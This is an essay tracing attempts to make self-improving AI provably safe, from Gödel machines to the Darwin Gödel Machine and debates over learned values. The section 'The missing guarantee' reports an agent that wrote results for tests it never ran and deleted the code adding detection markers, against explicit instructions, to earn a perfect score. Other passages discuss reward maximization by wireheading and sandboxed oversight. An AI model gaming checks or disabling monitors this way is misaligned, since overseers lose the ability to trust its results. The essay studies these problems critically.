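Sometimes the proof was wrong. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme called OMS with a four-page proof of its security. Two years later another team showed the scheme was easy to break, and the proof was found to contain an error nobody had noticed.

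These failures don't all matter equally for AI. A formal proof checker would have rejected the OMS proof, and Yudkowsky always had machine-checked proofs in mind. Rivest's attack and the side channels are more worrying because no checker could have caught them. In both cases the designers had proved what they set out to prove, but their description of the world left something out. Muehlhauser thought friendliness would be even harder to specify than security, because specifying it takes a good deal of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at.

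### When every generation shares the same mistake

A chain of proofs can't catch a wrong specification. Each version of the AI proves that the next one will pursue the same goal, so if the goal is wrong at the start, it is wrong in every later version.

If *q* is the chance that the specification is fatally wrong, and *p* is the risk in each of *n* rewrites, the chance of a good outcome is about (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Yudkowsky's suggested confidence of 90% makes *q* equal to 10%. With a million rewrites and a one-in-a-million risk each time, the AI turns out well about 33% of the time. If proofs remove the risk from rewriting, this rises to 90%, and further proofs about the code can't raise it. With only a hundred rewrites, the chance is already 89.99% without any proofs, so they hardly help.

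The wrong-specification objection limits what the argument can achieve but doesn't defeat it. A shared error does its damage once and does not compound, which is an advantage over a million separate gambles. But an AI that preserves its goals perfectly also preserves any bad ones. Yudkowsky and colleagues saw the danger of freezing today's values, and remarked that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested that the goal might instead be to do what people would ask for if they knew more, thought faster and could consider more moral arguments. The specification would then include the capacity for correction, but somebody would still have to specify that capacity correctly.

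In 2005 Yudkowsky hoped the AI itself could help by treating its programmers' fallible thinking as part of the process that created it, examining that whole process, and reporting anything a human would call a mistake. He admitted he was still trying to figure out how to do this.

Errors in the proofs are probably a smaller problem. Gwern collected anecdotes about mistakes in published mathematics in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* and found that flawed proofs are common but false theorems are much rarer. One editor of *Mathematical Reviews* estimated that perhaps half the proofs of new results were wrong, though most of the results were true. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition and could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. This suggests that mathematicians' intuition is often right even when their proofs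 are wrong, but it's doubtful how much that helps here, since nobody has a tested intuition for which AI designs are friendly.

Gwern also pointed out that any chance of a mistake in an argument limits how confident anyone can be about very rare events. If a safety proof has a one in a thousand chance of resting on a fatal mistake, the AI's builders can't claim a total risk of one in a billion, even if the theorem implies it. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the institute's approach, makes the same basic objection that a future proof of friendliness may be wrong.

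### Did anyone show that proof was necessary?

MIRI accepted most of these limits and replied that proof was necessary but not sufficient. Muehlhauser wrote, "If we prove it correct, it might work," and said that without a proof "it definitely won't work." The first claim is modest and hard to dispute, but nobody at MIRI established the second, which is very strong.

Taken literally, the claim is false for software in general, since many programs work although nobody has proved anything about them. At best, the argument shows that the builders of an unproved AI could not *know* that it would stay friendly. By Yudkowsky's 2002 rule, that is enough reason not to build the AI, but it doesn't mean the AI would fail.

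Fallenstein offers a better defense, that formal proof is the only method we know for becoming extremely confident about situations we can't simulate. How much this supports the case depends on whether every step needs extreme confidence, and therefore on the first two premises. If errors are recoverable, and an outside check catches and reverses 99.9% of bad rewrites, then a million rewrites at a one-in-a-million risk leave the goals intact 99.9% of the time instead of 37%. This was more or less Yudkowsky's own approach in 2000. He had a serious reason to distrust it, since the check might stop working once the AI was cleverer than the people running it. Logic can't settle whether that would happen, because it depends on how fast AI will improve and how well people can supervise it.

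Muehlhauser also asked about an imaginary John Doe, who feels that he could modify his own mind many times and keep his values if he had long enough to think about each change. Fallenstein thought Doe was probably wrong, because the changes people make to themselves are tiny compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, and a self-improving AI would probably go much further than that. If Doe did succeed, Fallenstein expected him to do it by proving theorems and having a computer check them. Muehlhauser agreed that people hardly modify themselves. Even when he went from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, his brain kept the same basic learning algorithms. These replies show that ordinary human stability is weak evidence about an AI that redesigns itself, but they don't show that formal proof is the only alternative to human judgment.

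The institute's own circle did not always treat proof as the only route to safe AI. Wilson wrote in 2005 that if strong verification was impossible, AI development should go ahead with the best probabilistic methods, perhaps after people had found ways to enhance human intelligence. Yudkowsky and colleagues listed emulations of people with known motivations as another possible route, though nobody would have formal proofs about the values of an emulated brain. By 2013, Muehlhauser was suggesting that perhaps only the top control layer of an AI would need to be suitable for proofs. Fallenstein disagreed and expected the AI to prove theorems about all its parts, though some of these theorems would be as limited as a guarantee that an image-recognition program finishes on time.

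It was also unclear whether anyone could carry out the plan. Muehlhauser told Fallenstein that formal verification did not seem to scale well at all. One of the best results of the period was a proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has about 7,500 lines of code. Schneier's *Proving a Computer Program's Correctness* reports that the proof took an average of six people more than five years, or about 250 lines per person per year. Fallenstein replied that future AIs would be smarter than people, would not get bored by long chains of lemmas, and might have mathematical intuitions that were easy to translate into formal proofs. This looked optimistic in 2013, but later work has supported it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a Microsoft team that used language models to produce over 100,000 lines of machine-checked proofs about standard algorithms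 within weeks.

Richard Loosemore had a more basic objection, which more computing power would not answer. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) argued that any AI that worked would be a complex system, in which many simple parts interact to produce large-scale patterns that nobody can derive from the rules for the parts. His example was Conway's Game of Life, where a few rules about neighboring squares on a grid produce many kinds of moving shapes. He therefore thought absolute guarantees of friendliness were impossible, although there might be other indications of it.

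Yudkowsky answered part of this well in his 2006 chapter. Henry Rice proved that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program does even something as simple as multiplication. Engineers still build chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they can understand. Similarly, a civil engineer only has to design one bridge that will hold a 30-ton truck, not predict whether an arbitrary structure would. Wilson likewise answered Loosemore that AIs suitable for formal verification would be more like software than living things.

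But this reply assumes that some design is understandable enough to verify and capable enough to be worth building. Wilson was looking for one in 2005, thought he would probably find it, and said he knew of nobody else working on the problem. In 2010, the only examples Yudkowsky and colleagues could give of machines that make provable improvements to themselves were what they called theoretical toy systems, chiefly Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

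## The Gödel machine: a program that rewrites itself only after a proof

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber (2003) presented it in *Gödel Machines* as an optimal problem solver and said little about safety. But the design specifies self-improvement by proof in great detail, and it shows how much a machine would have to know to justify even a modest change to itself.

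Schmidhuber, a researcher at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel. In 1931 Gödel showed that a formal system capable of arithmetic can express statements about itself, and that if the system is consistent, some true statements can't be proved within it. The machine relies on the first result to reason about its own code, but the second limits it because some useful rewrites may have no proof.

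### Axioms, search and switch

The machine runs two programs side by side. One is a solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for improvements to the solver, to itself and to anything else in memory. The designers give the searcher the usual axioms of logic, arithmetic and probability, along with axioms about:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one step to the next;
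- the costs of computing and acting, and which inputs count as rewards;
- the environment, and how it may respond to what the machine does;
- the machine's own initial program;
- the utility function, which defines what the machine is trying to maximize.

It may seem circular for a program to contain a full description of itself, but programmers know how to write a program that prints its own text, and the same trick works here. The utility function is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

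*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t*, *T* is the last step, and E is the average over whatever the axioms leave uncertain, given the present state of the machine and its surroundings.

The searcher tries short programs that generate proofs. These programs can extend a proof only with a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier theorems, so they cannot add an invalid step. Another instruction reads part of the machine's memory and adds its contents as a theorem, which lets the machine reason from what it has observed. Each program also writes a candidate for the new code.

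The search succeeds when a proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

*u*(switch at time *t*₁) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*₁)

"Do not switch" means continuing to run the old code, which would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later. Once the machine has proved the theorem, it checks that *t*₁ has not passed, waits until then, and hands control to the new code. The new code may then overwrite everything, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

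### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber proved that every such switch is "globally optimal" if the utility function can be written formally and the axioms are consistent. This means that starting the new code has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof takes only a few lines. The value of waiting already includes every rewrite the searcher would find later, so if one of those made waiting the better choice, the target theorem would be false and the machine could not have proved it.

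This last step needs more than consistency, because consistent axioms can be false. An axiom that the clinic never closes is consistent with the others, but a machine relying on it could prove that a useless rewrite was valuable. The theorem therefore guarantees the best choice only in the world the axioms describe.

"Globally optimal" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. It compares a rewrite with whatever this particular searcher would find in the time left, not with the best possible program, so a poor searcher sets a low standard. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

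People often asked Schmidhuber what would stop a later rewrite from being destructive. He answered that the first proof must take account of every later rewrite the new code might make. The machine also judges any change to its utility function by the old one, so it cannot adopt a bogus function that would give it huge rewards. This is close to the stability Yudkowsky wanted. But if the new code has its own proof searcher, Löb's theorem makes it hard for the old code to prove that whatever the new searcher proves is true.

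### A rewrite that saves time

Suppose a Gödel machine handles requests for the clinic's files. It earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and another request is always waiting. Each answer takes 10 steps, because the solver reads through a list of files from the top. The machine will run for a million steps. Its searcher runs on a separate processor, so it doesn't slow the solver down. The searcher can complete at most one proof every 10,000 steps.

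After 400,000 steps, the searcher has a candidate that replaces the list with an index and cuts the time per answer to 5 steps. Installing it would stop the solver for 1,000 steps. In this example, no program on this hardware could answer in fewer than 5 steps, so the new code leaves out the proof searcher, which would have nothing left to improve. The machine thus avoids the problem of trusting a new searcher.

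| Choice at step 400,000 | Correct answers in the remaining 600,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Keep the old code to the end | 60,000 |
| Wait for another rewrite, in the best possible case | 119,000 |
| Switch now | 119,800 |

The middle row assumes that the searcher finds an equally fast program at its next opportunity, 10,000 steps later, and that installing it takes no time. The solver would give 1,000 answers before the change and 118,000 after it. Switching now is still better, but to show this the machine would have to prove that:

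1. the new code takes 5 steps for every possible request, and no program could take fewer;
2. it answers every request correctly, including requests that nobody has made yet;
3. installing it takes at most 1,000 steps and doesn't damage the files;
4. requests will keep coming, and correct answers will keep earning rewards, until the machine's last step;
5. the old searcher cannot complete another proof for 10,000 steps;
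6. the machine can finish checking the proof before the moment the proof refers to.

A programmer would probably check the first three and install the index. The fourth is a claim about patients and staff, so reasoning about the code can't establish it. If requests arrived only every 20 steps, for example, the faster code would gain nothing.

The fifth is easy to overlook. If the searcher could complete another proof after only 1,000 steps, the best case for waiting would rise to 119,900 answers, and this argument for switching would fail, though almost anyone would still switch. Schmidhuber gives a similar example in which the machine doubles the speed of a subroutine. He suggests that the proof may be easy because the machine only has to show which choice has the higher utility, without calculating either utility. This helps, but the machine still has to establish an upper limit on what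 its future searching could achieve.

### What the design cannot do

Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber accepted this but thought nobody should worry about it, since people can't do much about unprovable improvements either. This is not very convincing, because people adopt improvements without proof all the time, by trying them and seeing what happens. Schmidhuber's own group had done the same in the 1990s with its "success-story algorithm", which let a learning program modify itself and then undid the changes that had not been followed by faster rewards. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but only the older method had actually been run.

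The time the search takes is a more immediate obstacle. The initial searcher gives each proof-generating program a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. In a language with 10 instructions, a program 20 instructions long would get a share of one in 10²⁰. If it needed a thousand steps to produce its proof, a computer running a billion steps per second would take about three million years to find that proof. Schmidhuber proved that this search has the best possible order of complexity, but that measure ignores constant factors like the 10²⁰ here, which do not grow as the problems get harder. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would have to use the slow one to find the proof that justifies the change. He left open which useful theorems designers should supply in advance.

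Schmidhuber pointed out that the environment axioms can be very weak, such as an axiom that some unknown computable process generates the machine's inputs. Stronger axioms let the machine prove that more rewrites are useful, but they are also more likely to be wrong. The designers can add probabilities to express their uncertainty, though they still have to get the probabilities roughly right.

Like any chain of proofs, the theorem doesn't show that the machine's goals are good, because it holds for any utility function that can be written down. The Gödel machine is therefore an account of stable self-improvement, not of friendliness. If the clinic had rewarded every answer instead of every correct answer, the machine could have proved that it would do best by refusing everyone without looking anything up. Schmidhuber noted that in some environments a machine would maximize its reward by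 "becoming dumb", deleting most of its software and repeating one pleasurable action forever.

### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked on implementing the Gödel machine. In 2011 he and Schmidhuber described what they had learned from building a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) on which a first Gödel machine could run. Their 2012 chapter "Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation", in *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, covered the theory of programs that inspect themselves.

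According to MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), the inspection problem was more or less solved by October 2013. Steunebrink had built Sleight, a system in which a running program could read and change its own code, its variables and the record of what it was currently doing. Sleight divided the program's operation into tiny blocks and allowed interruptions between them, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer had about 50 million chances per second to examine itself. A program could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine it ran on.

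The proofs were still missing. Steunebrink was working on how to give a program a formal description of the system running it, and he told MIRI that Löb's theorem might be an obstacle. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they normally reason about something that doesn't change, and here they would have to reason about running code that included the prover itself. He doubted that anyone would simply program a Gödel machine, start it and wait. He thought AI systems might need something more like a childhood, with frequent tests and corrections, and he was also working on a system of that kind.

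Meanwhile, Schmidhuber's research on neural networks was doing well. In *On Fast Deep Nets for AGI Vision*, published in the same conference volume as the implementation paper, Schmidhuber, Cireşan and colleagues (2011) reported that their networks had come first in a series of image-recognition contests. They described universal problem solvers as mathematically sound but not yet practical.

### Tests in place of proofs

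The idea returned in the 2020s, after language models had learned to write code. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the self-reference but dropped the requirement for a proof. Its agent starts with a goal stated in ordinary language. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the agent then reads its own code, measures its performance, has a language model modify the running code, and repeats the process. Yin and colleagues reported that it outperformed hand-designed agents in several domains.

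Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explained in *Darwin Gödel Machine* why they gave up on proof. Even a change as promising as adding a tool for running tests can help one programming agent and confuse another, depending on how the agent's language model was trained and what the task is. A language model is only arithmetic, so axioms about the hardware would cover its computation, but nobody knows how to use them to prove how well the model will fix bugs.

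Their system starts with one simple agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set, and the best agents attempt up to 200.
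4. Any agent that works and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent had made its file editing more precise and had learned to attempt a task several times and have a language model choose among the results. Scores in its lineage fell twice before rising again. A Gödel machine could also accept a temporary loss, but only after proving that it would lead to a greater gain later.

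Robeyns and colleagues independently built a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which has no such open-ended archive. SICA's scores in the table come from *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), and the other scores come from Zhang and colleagues. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages.

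| System | Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Part of SWE-bench Verified | 17% | 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Part of SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | All of Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Same SWE-bench agents with a newer language model | 200 SWE-bench tasks | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Same SWE-bench agents on a test they had not trained for | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |

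The last two rows matter most because they suggest the agents had not merely adapted to one model or one set of questions. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with the original agent making all the changes, and again without the archive. Both versions did worse, so the agents' changes to themselves contributed to later progress.

Work in 2026 has extended this approach without restoring the proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it chose parents or managed the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) moves beyond programming tasks and lets agents edit the procedure they use to improve themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* cites a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure's true value would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. But the true value depends on descendants that do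 not exist yet, so the system has to estimate it from samples.

Scores have also risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* cites a 2026 result by Liu and colleagues of 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. Their system used a different language model from earlier ones, so the gain is not all due to better self-improvement.

### The missing guarantee

In one of the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, an agent clearly cheated. The language model sometimes wrote results for software tests it had never run, and Zhang and colleagues set the system the task of stopping this. Their code added special markers whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool, and the agent lost points. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications because it had deleted the code that added the markers, against explicit instructions, so the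 detector had no markers to find. The best agent that addressed the problem honestly scored 1.67.

A proof requirement probably would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the specification. If the utility function had been the score, a Gödel machine could have proved that deleting the markers would raise it, and would then have deleted them. Keeping the test secret is only a partial remedy. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents and found that cheating was more common when the code was visible, but this agent still succeeded by changing the evidence that the code relied on.

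Dropping the proof requirement removed any assurance about cases outside the test. If a rewrite introduces a serious mistake that affects one task in a thousand, a test of 200 randomly chosen tasks will miss it about 82% of the time. A programming test also doesn't measure what an agent would do with its abilities. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) similarly argues that higher benchmark scores do not by themselves establish safety or improvement beyond the tasks tested. Zhang and colleagues agreed that a good score was not enough, and warned that repeated self-modification might amplify a fault that the benchmark did not measure.

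In another sense little was lost, because Steunebrink's project had not yet proved a rewrite useful. Instead of requiring proofs, Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and kept every version so that people could trace a change and reverse it. This is closer to the error recovery that Yudkowsky favored in 2000 than to the proofs he wanted by 2004. The system also rewrote only the Python code around the language model, which helped because a person can read that code. The model that proposed the changes stayed fixed, but it was a large neural network that nobody could read.

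## Why brain-like AI was thought unsafe, and who disagreed

Long before anyone let a language model rewrite an agent's code, Yudkowsky argued against building a powerful AI out of parts that nobody understands. He put the case most directly in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", a 2008 blog post that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) included in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a record of his long argument with the economist Robin Hanson. The post lists five popular plans for creating AI:

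- run the best neural networks on a computer as fast as the brain;
- wait for the Internet to become complex enough to think;
- enter a huge number of common-sense facts and let the computer reason about them;
- scan a human brain and duplicate its parts;
- evolve a mind by simulated natural selection.

Yudkowsky thought people liked these plans because they offered hope of AI without an understanding of intelligence. His complaint covered symbolic methods as well as brain-like ones, since one of the plans was to enter facts, much as Cyc did. He accepted that duplicating a brain or evolving a mind would eventually work, although evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. But he thought the builders could not predict what the result would do. He compared them to people who know nothing about flight except that birds can do it. Someone who understands lift can see how a machine could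 fly without being much like a bird.

### A goal that nobody can locate

Suppose the clinic trains a large network to control access to its files and rewards it for every right answer. The line of code that gives the reward is easy to read, but it only adjusts the weights during training. Afterwards, the weights alone determine who sees what. If all the owners in the training data requested their files by day and all the strangers made their requests at night, "refuse strangers" and "refuse people at night" would earn identical rewards. The weights might encode either rule, or a mixture that has no name, and nobody could locate the network's goal by inspecting it.

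This becomes more serious when an AI rewrites itself. A Gödel machine can compare its old code with the new because its designers wrote the utility function as a formula. An AI whose goal is spread across its weights has no formula to put into the theorem, so it can't state what it would need to prove and would have to rely on tests.

In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky called neural networks opaque and objected to evolutionary programming on related grounds. Evolution selects code that does what the designers ask in the cases they try, but the code may also do something else. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls persuading an AI developer that finding the right fitness measure for an evolutionary algorithm would not make it safe. The 2006 chapter's "nightmare scenario" was a world with a full stock of mature, powerful techniques, none suitable for Friendly AI, in which researchers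 would have to redo three decades of work. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he still held that a project must have worked with safety in mind from the ground up.

Opacity was also a practical problem. Scientific American describes how Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to drive a Humvee. It drove well until it came to a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He eventually worked out that the network had been steering by the grass at the side of the road, which the bridge didn't have. His network was tiny by later standards. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* gives the example of AlexNet, an image classifier with over 60 million weights. Reading them at one per second would take nearly two years and probably wouldn't help the reader understand the network.

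A reader quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* objected that people can build things they don't understand, since machine learning routinely produces algorithms that outperform the alternatives even though nobody understands them. The objection is right about what people can build, but it doesn't answer the worry about prediction, because Pomerleau's network also performed well until it reached the bridge.

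Hanson's more fundamental objection was that some systems are just "a mass of details", and that the only way to master them is to master the details. If intelligence is like that, AI has no equivalent of lift for anyone to discover. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a different question from whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time. That distinction is fair, but his plan required both that such insights exist and that someone find them soon enough.

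### Copying a person or copying some of the parts

Hanson thought that AIs modeled on whole brain emulations would match human values more reliably than other designs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which includes "augmentation" among its methods of control. *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* (Artir, 2016) explains augmentation as starting with a system whose motives are already roughly human, or at least benevolent, and making it more intelligent.

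An emulation of a kind person is the obvious candidate for a safe brain-like AI, and people have long experience of what human minds can and can't do. But Bostrom pointed out that we can learn little from this experience about how a mind would respond to enhancement. An artificial mind's response might in principle be easier to understand, if its designers had planned for enhancement.

Bostrom was more worried about neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any particular brain. Researchers might discover enough from brain scans to imitate how the cortex learns long before they could reproduce one person's memories and affections. The resulting machine could be as hard to inspect as an emulation but lack human motives. Bostrom feared that such a machine might be especially unsafe, and that efforts to build emulations might produce one by accident.

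To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that AI designed from scratch has a 70% chance of turning out well. If emulations came first, they would bring a 5% risk of their own, but they would help people prepare for later AI and raise its chance of success to 80%. The overall chance would then be 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%, so emulation looks like the better route. But if the effort to build emulations produces neuromorphic AI half the time, and neuromorphic AI has only a 50% chance of turning out well, the overall chance drops to 63%. The effort would have to yield real emulations about 77% of the time to match the 70% chance from designing AI from scratch.

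### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted machines to learn human values instead of having programmers write them down. In a 2001 paper, he proposed giving AI an innate emotion of "unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as their basic values, so that they would be rewarded for human happiness and punished for unhappiness. Hibbard (2005) argued in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that natural intelligence depends on reinforcement learning, so artificial intelligence probably must too.

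Yudkowsky replied to this proposal with a story of a galaxy full of tiny smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the story self-contradictory because it assumed an AI brilliant enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person, a distinction even simple neural networks could learn.

In an email to Hibbard that June, Yudkowsky answered that telling two pictures apart is trivial, because their pixels differ. The hard part is sorting new pictures into good and bad examples the way Hibbard would. That information isn't in the pictures. The AI has to infer it from the examples it has already seen, and several rules may fit them equally well:

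| Picture | In the training data? | Does it show a smiling person? | Does it show a mouth that curves up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frowning person | Yes | No | No |
| Boat | Yes | No | No |
| Molecule-sized smiley face | No | No | Yes |

The two rules agree on everything in the training data. An AI that had learned the second rule could recognize that the molecule was not a person and would still count it as a good example.

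Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Magical Categories* supports this by counting the possibilities. Four black-or-white pixels can form 16 pictures, and there are 65,536 ways to sort those pictures into smiles and everything else. If somebody labels ten of the pictures, 64 ways still fit the labels. A 256-by-256 picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Any realistic set of labels would still leave an enormous number of ways that fit.

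The count shows that examples alone can't determine the concept, but not that an AI would probably choose a bad one. Learning programs favor some kinds of rule over others instead of choosing at random, and Yudkowsky agreed that everything depends on which kinds they favor. He illustrated the danger with a story about an army network that seemed to recognize camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, though he admitted that he had never found a source for it. Pomerleau's Humvee is better evidence of the same danger.

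Shane Legg challenged the weakest part of the argument in a comment on the post. He had recently written a doctoral thesis at IDSIA, Schmidhuber's laboratory, and later co-founded DeepMind. He agreed that maximizing happy faces was a bad goal, because it was too shallow to capture what Hibbard meant. But he thought that intelligence largely consists of forming deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine might fill the world with smiley faces if that was its goal, but not because it confused faces with happiness.

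Yudkowsky replied that no single deep abstraction is the right one for a given example. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an item for sale, and all three categories are real and useful. He added that Legg's point, if true, would weaken Hibbard's position further. Hibbard had tied the reward to smiles, so a machine that understood the difference between smiles and happiness would still pursue smiles.

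*Magical Categories* ends with a similar point. Once it was powerful enough, an AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles, even if its concept of a human smile matched Hibbard's exactly. Hibbard had already changed his plan in a 2004 paper, which proposed using expressions of human agreement to train the AI's definition of happiness, and then using happiness to reward everything else the AI did. Yudkowsky thought this would lead to large numbers of easily made objects that resembled programmers saying yes.

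By 2014 Hibbard had a better answer. He still thought that people could not describe their values with any set of rules and that AI should learn them statistically. But the AI would now judge outcomes at one time by the values people held at another. If a plan involved rewiring people to approve of it, the AI would judge it by the values they held before the rewiring. This stops the AI from manufacturing approval, though it still has to learn the original values correctly.

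### Knowing human values and having them

The argument continued for years in the comments on *Magical Categories*. Several readers shared Hibbard's intuition that anything clever enough to be dangerous would know what people meant. Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, replied that an AI could be good enough at programming to create a superintelligence but still too dumb to understand human values. The superintelligence would understand them, but by then it would already have other goals and no reason to adopt ours.

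One commenter thought this problem was artificial, arising because designers prevent what the AI learns from changing its goal. If its moral sense could improve along with its other abilities, the commenter argued, a smarter AI would be better at ethics, just as it would be better at mathematics. Another reader pointed out that an AI free to edit its goal could satisfy it most easily by changing it to something trivial, like increasing a counter. Schmidhuber's design avoids this, but only by protecting the old goal whether it is good or bad, so neither an editable goal nor a protected one is safe by itself.

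Richard Loosemore wanted to remove the wall altogether. Besides arguing that nobody can derive a complex system's behavior from the rules for its parts, he proposed a way to make such a system stable. In the smiley-face story, a single goal overrides everything else the AI knows. Loosemore would instead spread an AI's motives over a very large number of weak constraints, each with a slight influence on what it does. In his design, a plan to rewire people's faces would conflict with thousands of things the AI had learned about people, which together would rule it out.

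The appeal of using many constraints is that no individual one has to be very reliable, and damage to a few hardly matters. As a rough illustration, suppose 1,001 constraints vote on every plan, and each is right only 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than once in 10 billion votes. Loosemore's constraints would adjust to one another instead of voting, but the principle is similar.

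However, the calculation assumes that the constraints fail independently. Constraints that an AI learns from the same data can share a mistake, as every part of Pomerleau's network presumably did about the grass. If there is a 1% chance that most of them are wrong together, adding more constraints can't reduce the risk much below 1%. Loosemore's design would protect an AI against random drift, but not against learning the wrong thing in the first place.

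In 2015 Jacob Cannell, a writer on the forum LessWrong, gave the most confident defense of brain-like AI. He argued that the brain is a universal learning machine, in which evolution supplied a general learning algorithm and some simple drives, and experience supplies almost everything else. Consistent with this, when neuroscientists routed signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part learned to process images. Cannell expected AI to work much the same way, because he thought a general learner was the practical way to get general intelligence.

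If Cannell was right, some of the standard disaster stories were unlikely. In a famous one, an AI turns the world into paperclips. Cannell replied that "paperclip" is a complicated concept and would be hard to install as a learning machine's goal, even on purpose. He thought simple drives, such as curiosity and a desire for control, would be much easier to specify but tended to be dangerous too.

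Cannell acknowledged that the parts responsible for altruism might not work, or might lose influence as the AI developed. The AI's empathy might extend only to its creator, in which case it could behave strangely after the creator died. He knew of no realistic proposal for building altruism into a machine-learning system. One reader replied that most AIs wouldn't need altruism, since nobody wants a car that drives to wherever it guesses they would like to go. Cannell agreed about specialized systems but thought the general systems that managed them would still need it.

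This concession weakens the hope that human-like learning would produce human-like values. By Cannell's own account, children become kind partly because innate drives make other people's feelings matter to them, and the learning algorithm doesn't supply those drives. A machine could copy the algorithm perfectly and still lack them. Its designers would then face a smaller version of Hibbard's problem, which might be easier but was still unsolved.

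### Whether proof was possible, and whether to wait for it

Legg also doubted that anyone could prove an AI friendly. In 2006 he sketched an argument that such a proof was impossible, but the argument failed. However, his thesis proved a related result about programs that predict sequences of 0s and 1s.

For any prediction program, one can build a sequence by always choosing the opposite of what it predicts. If the program predicts that each digit will repeat the last one, the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the program is wrong every time. The sequence is only slightly more complex than the program, because the program plus the instruction "do the opposite" is enough to generate it. So a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be at least roughly that complex. By a version of Gödel's theorem, a formal system can't prove that any particular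 program is more complex than a certain limit. Beyond that limit, powerful predictors exist, but nobody can prove that any given program is one of them.

*On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* suggests by analogy that provable friendliness may be impossible too, and that the first superintelligence will probably come from tinkering. The analogy has two weaknesses. First, as a reader of the post noted, a safety proof doesn't have to show that the AI is powerful. It could assume the AI is powerful and show that it is then safe. Second, as Hibbard found, the sequences behind Legg's result take an enormous amount of computation. A simple program can still learn every sequence whose *n*th digit takes at most 2ⁿ steps to compute. By the 400th digit, that allows more steps than the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of all the operations the universe can have performed, about 10¹²⁰.

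Yudkowsky's general reply to claims of impossibility, quoted in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, was that such claims cover every approach anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute them. This is a good reason to keep trying, but not much evidence that trying will succeed. Legg's practical objection was harder to dismiss. He compared the Singularity Institute's plan to betting everything on one "highly constrained horse", and thought the institute would do better to fund several promising teams and drop those that made no progress.

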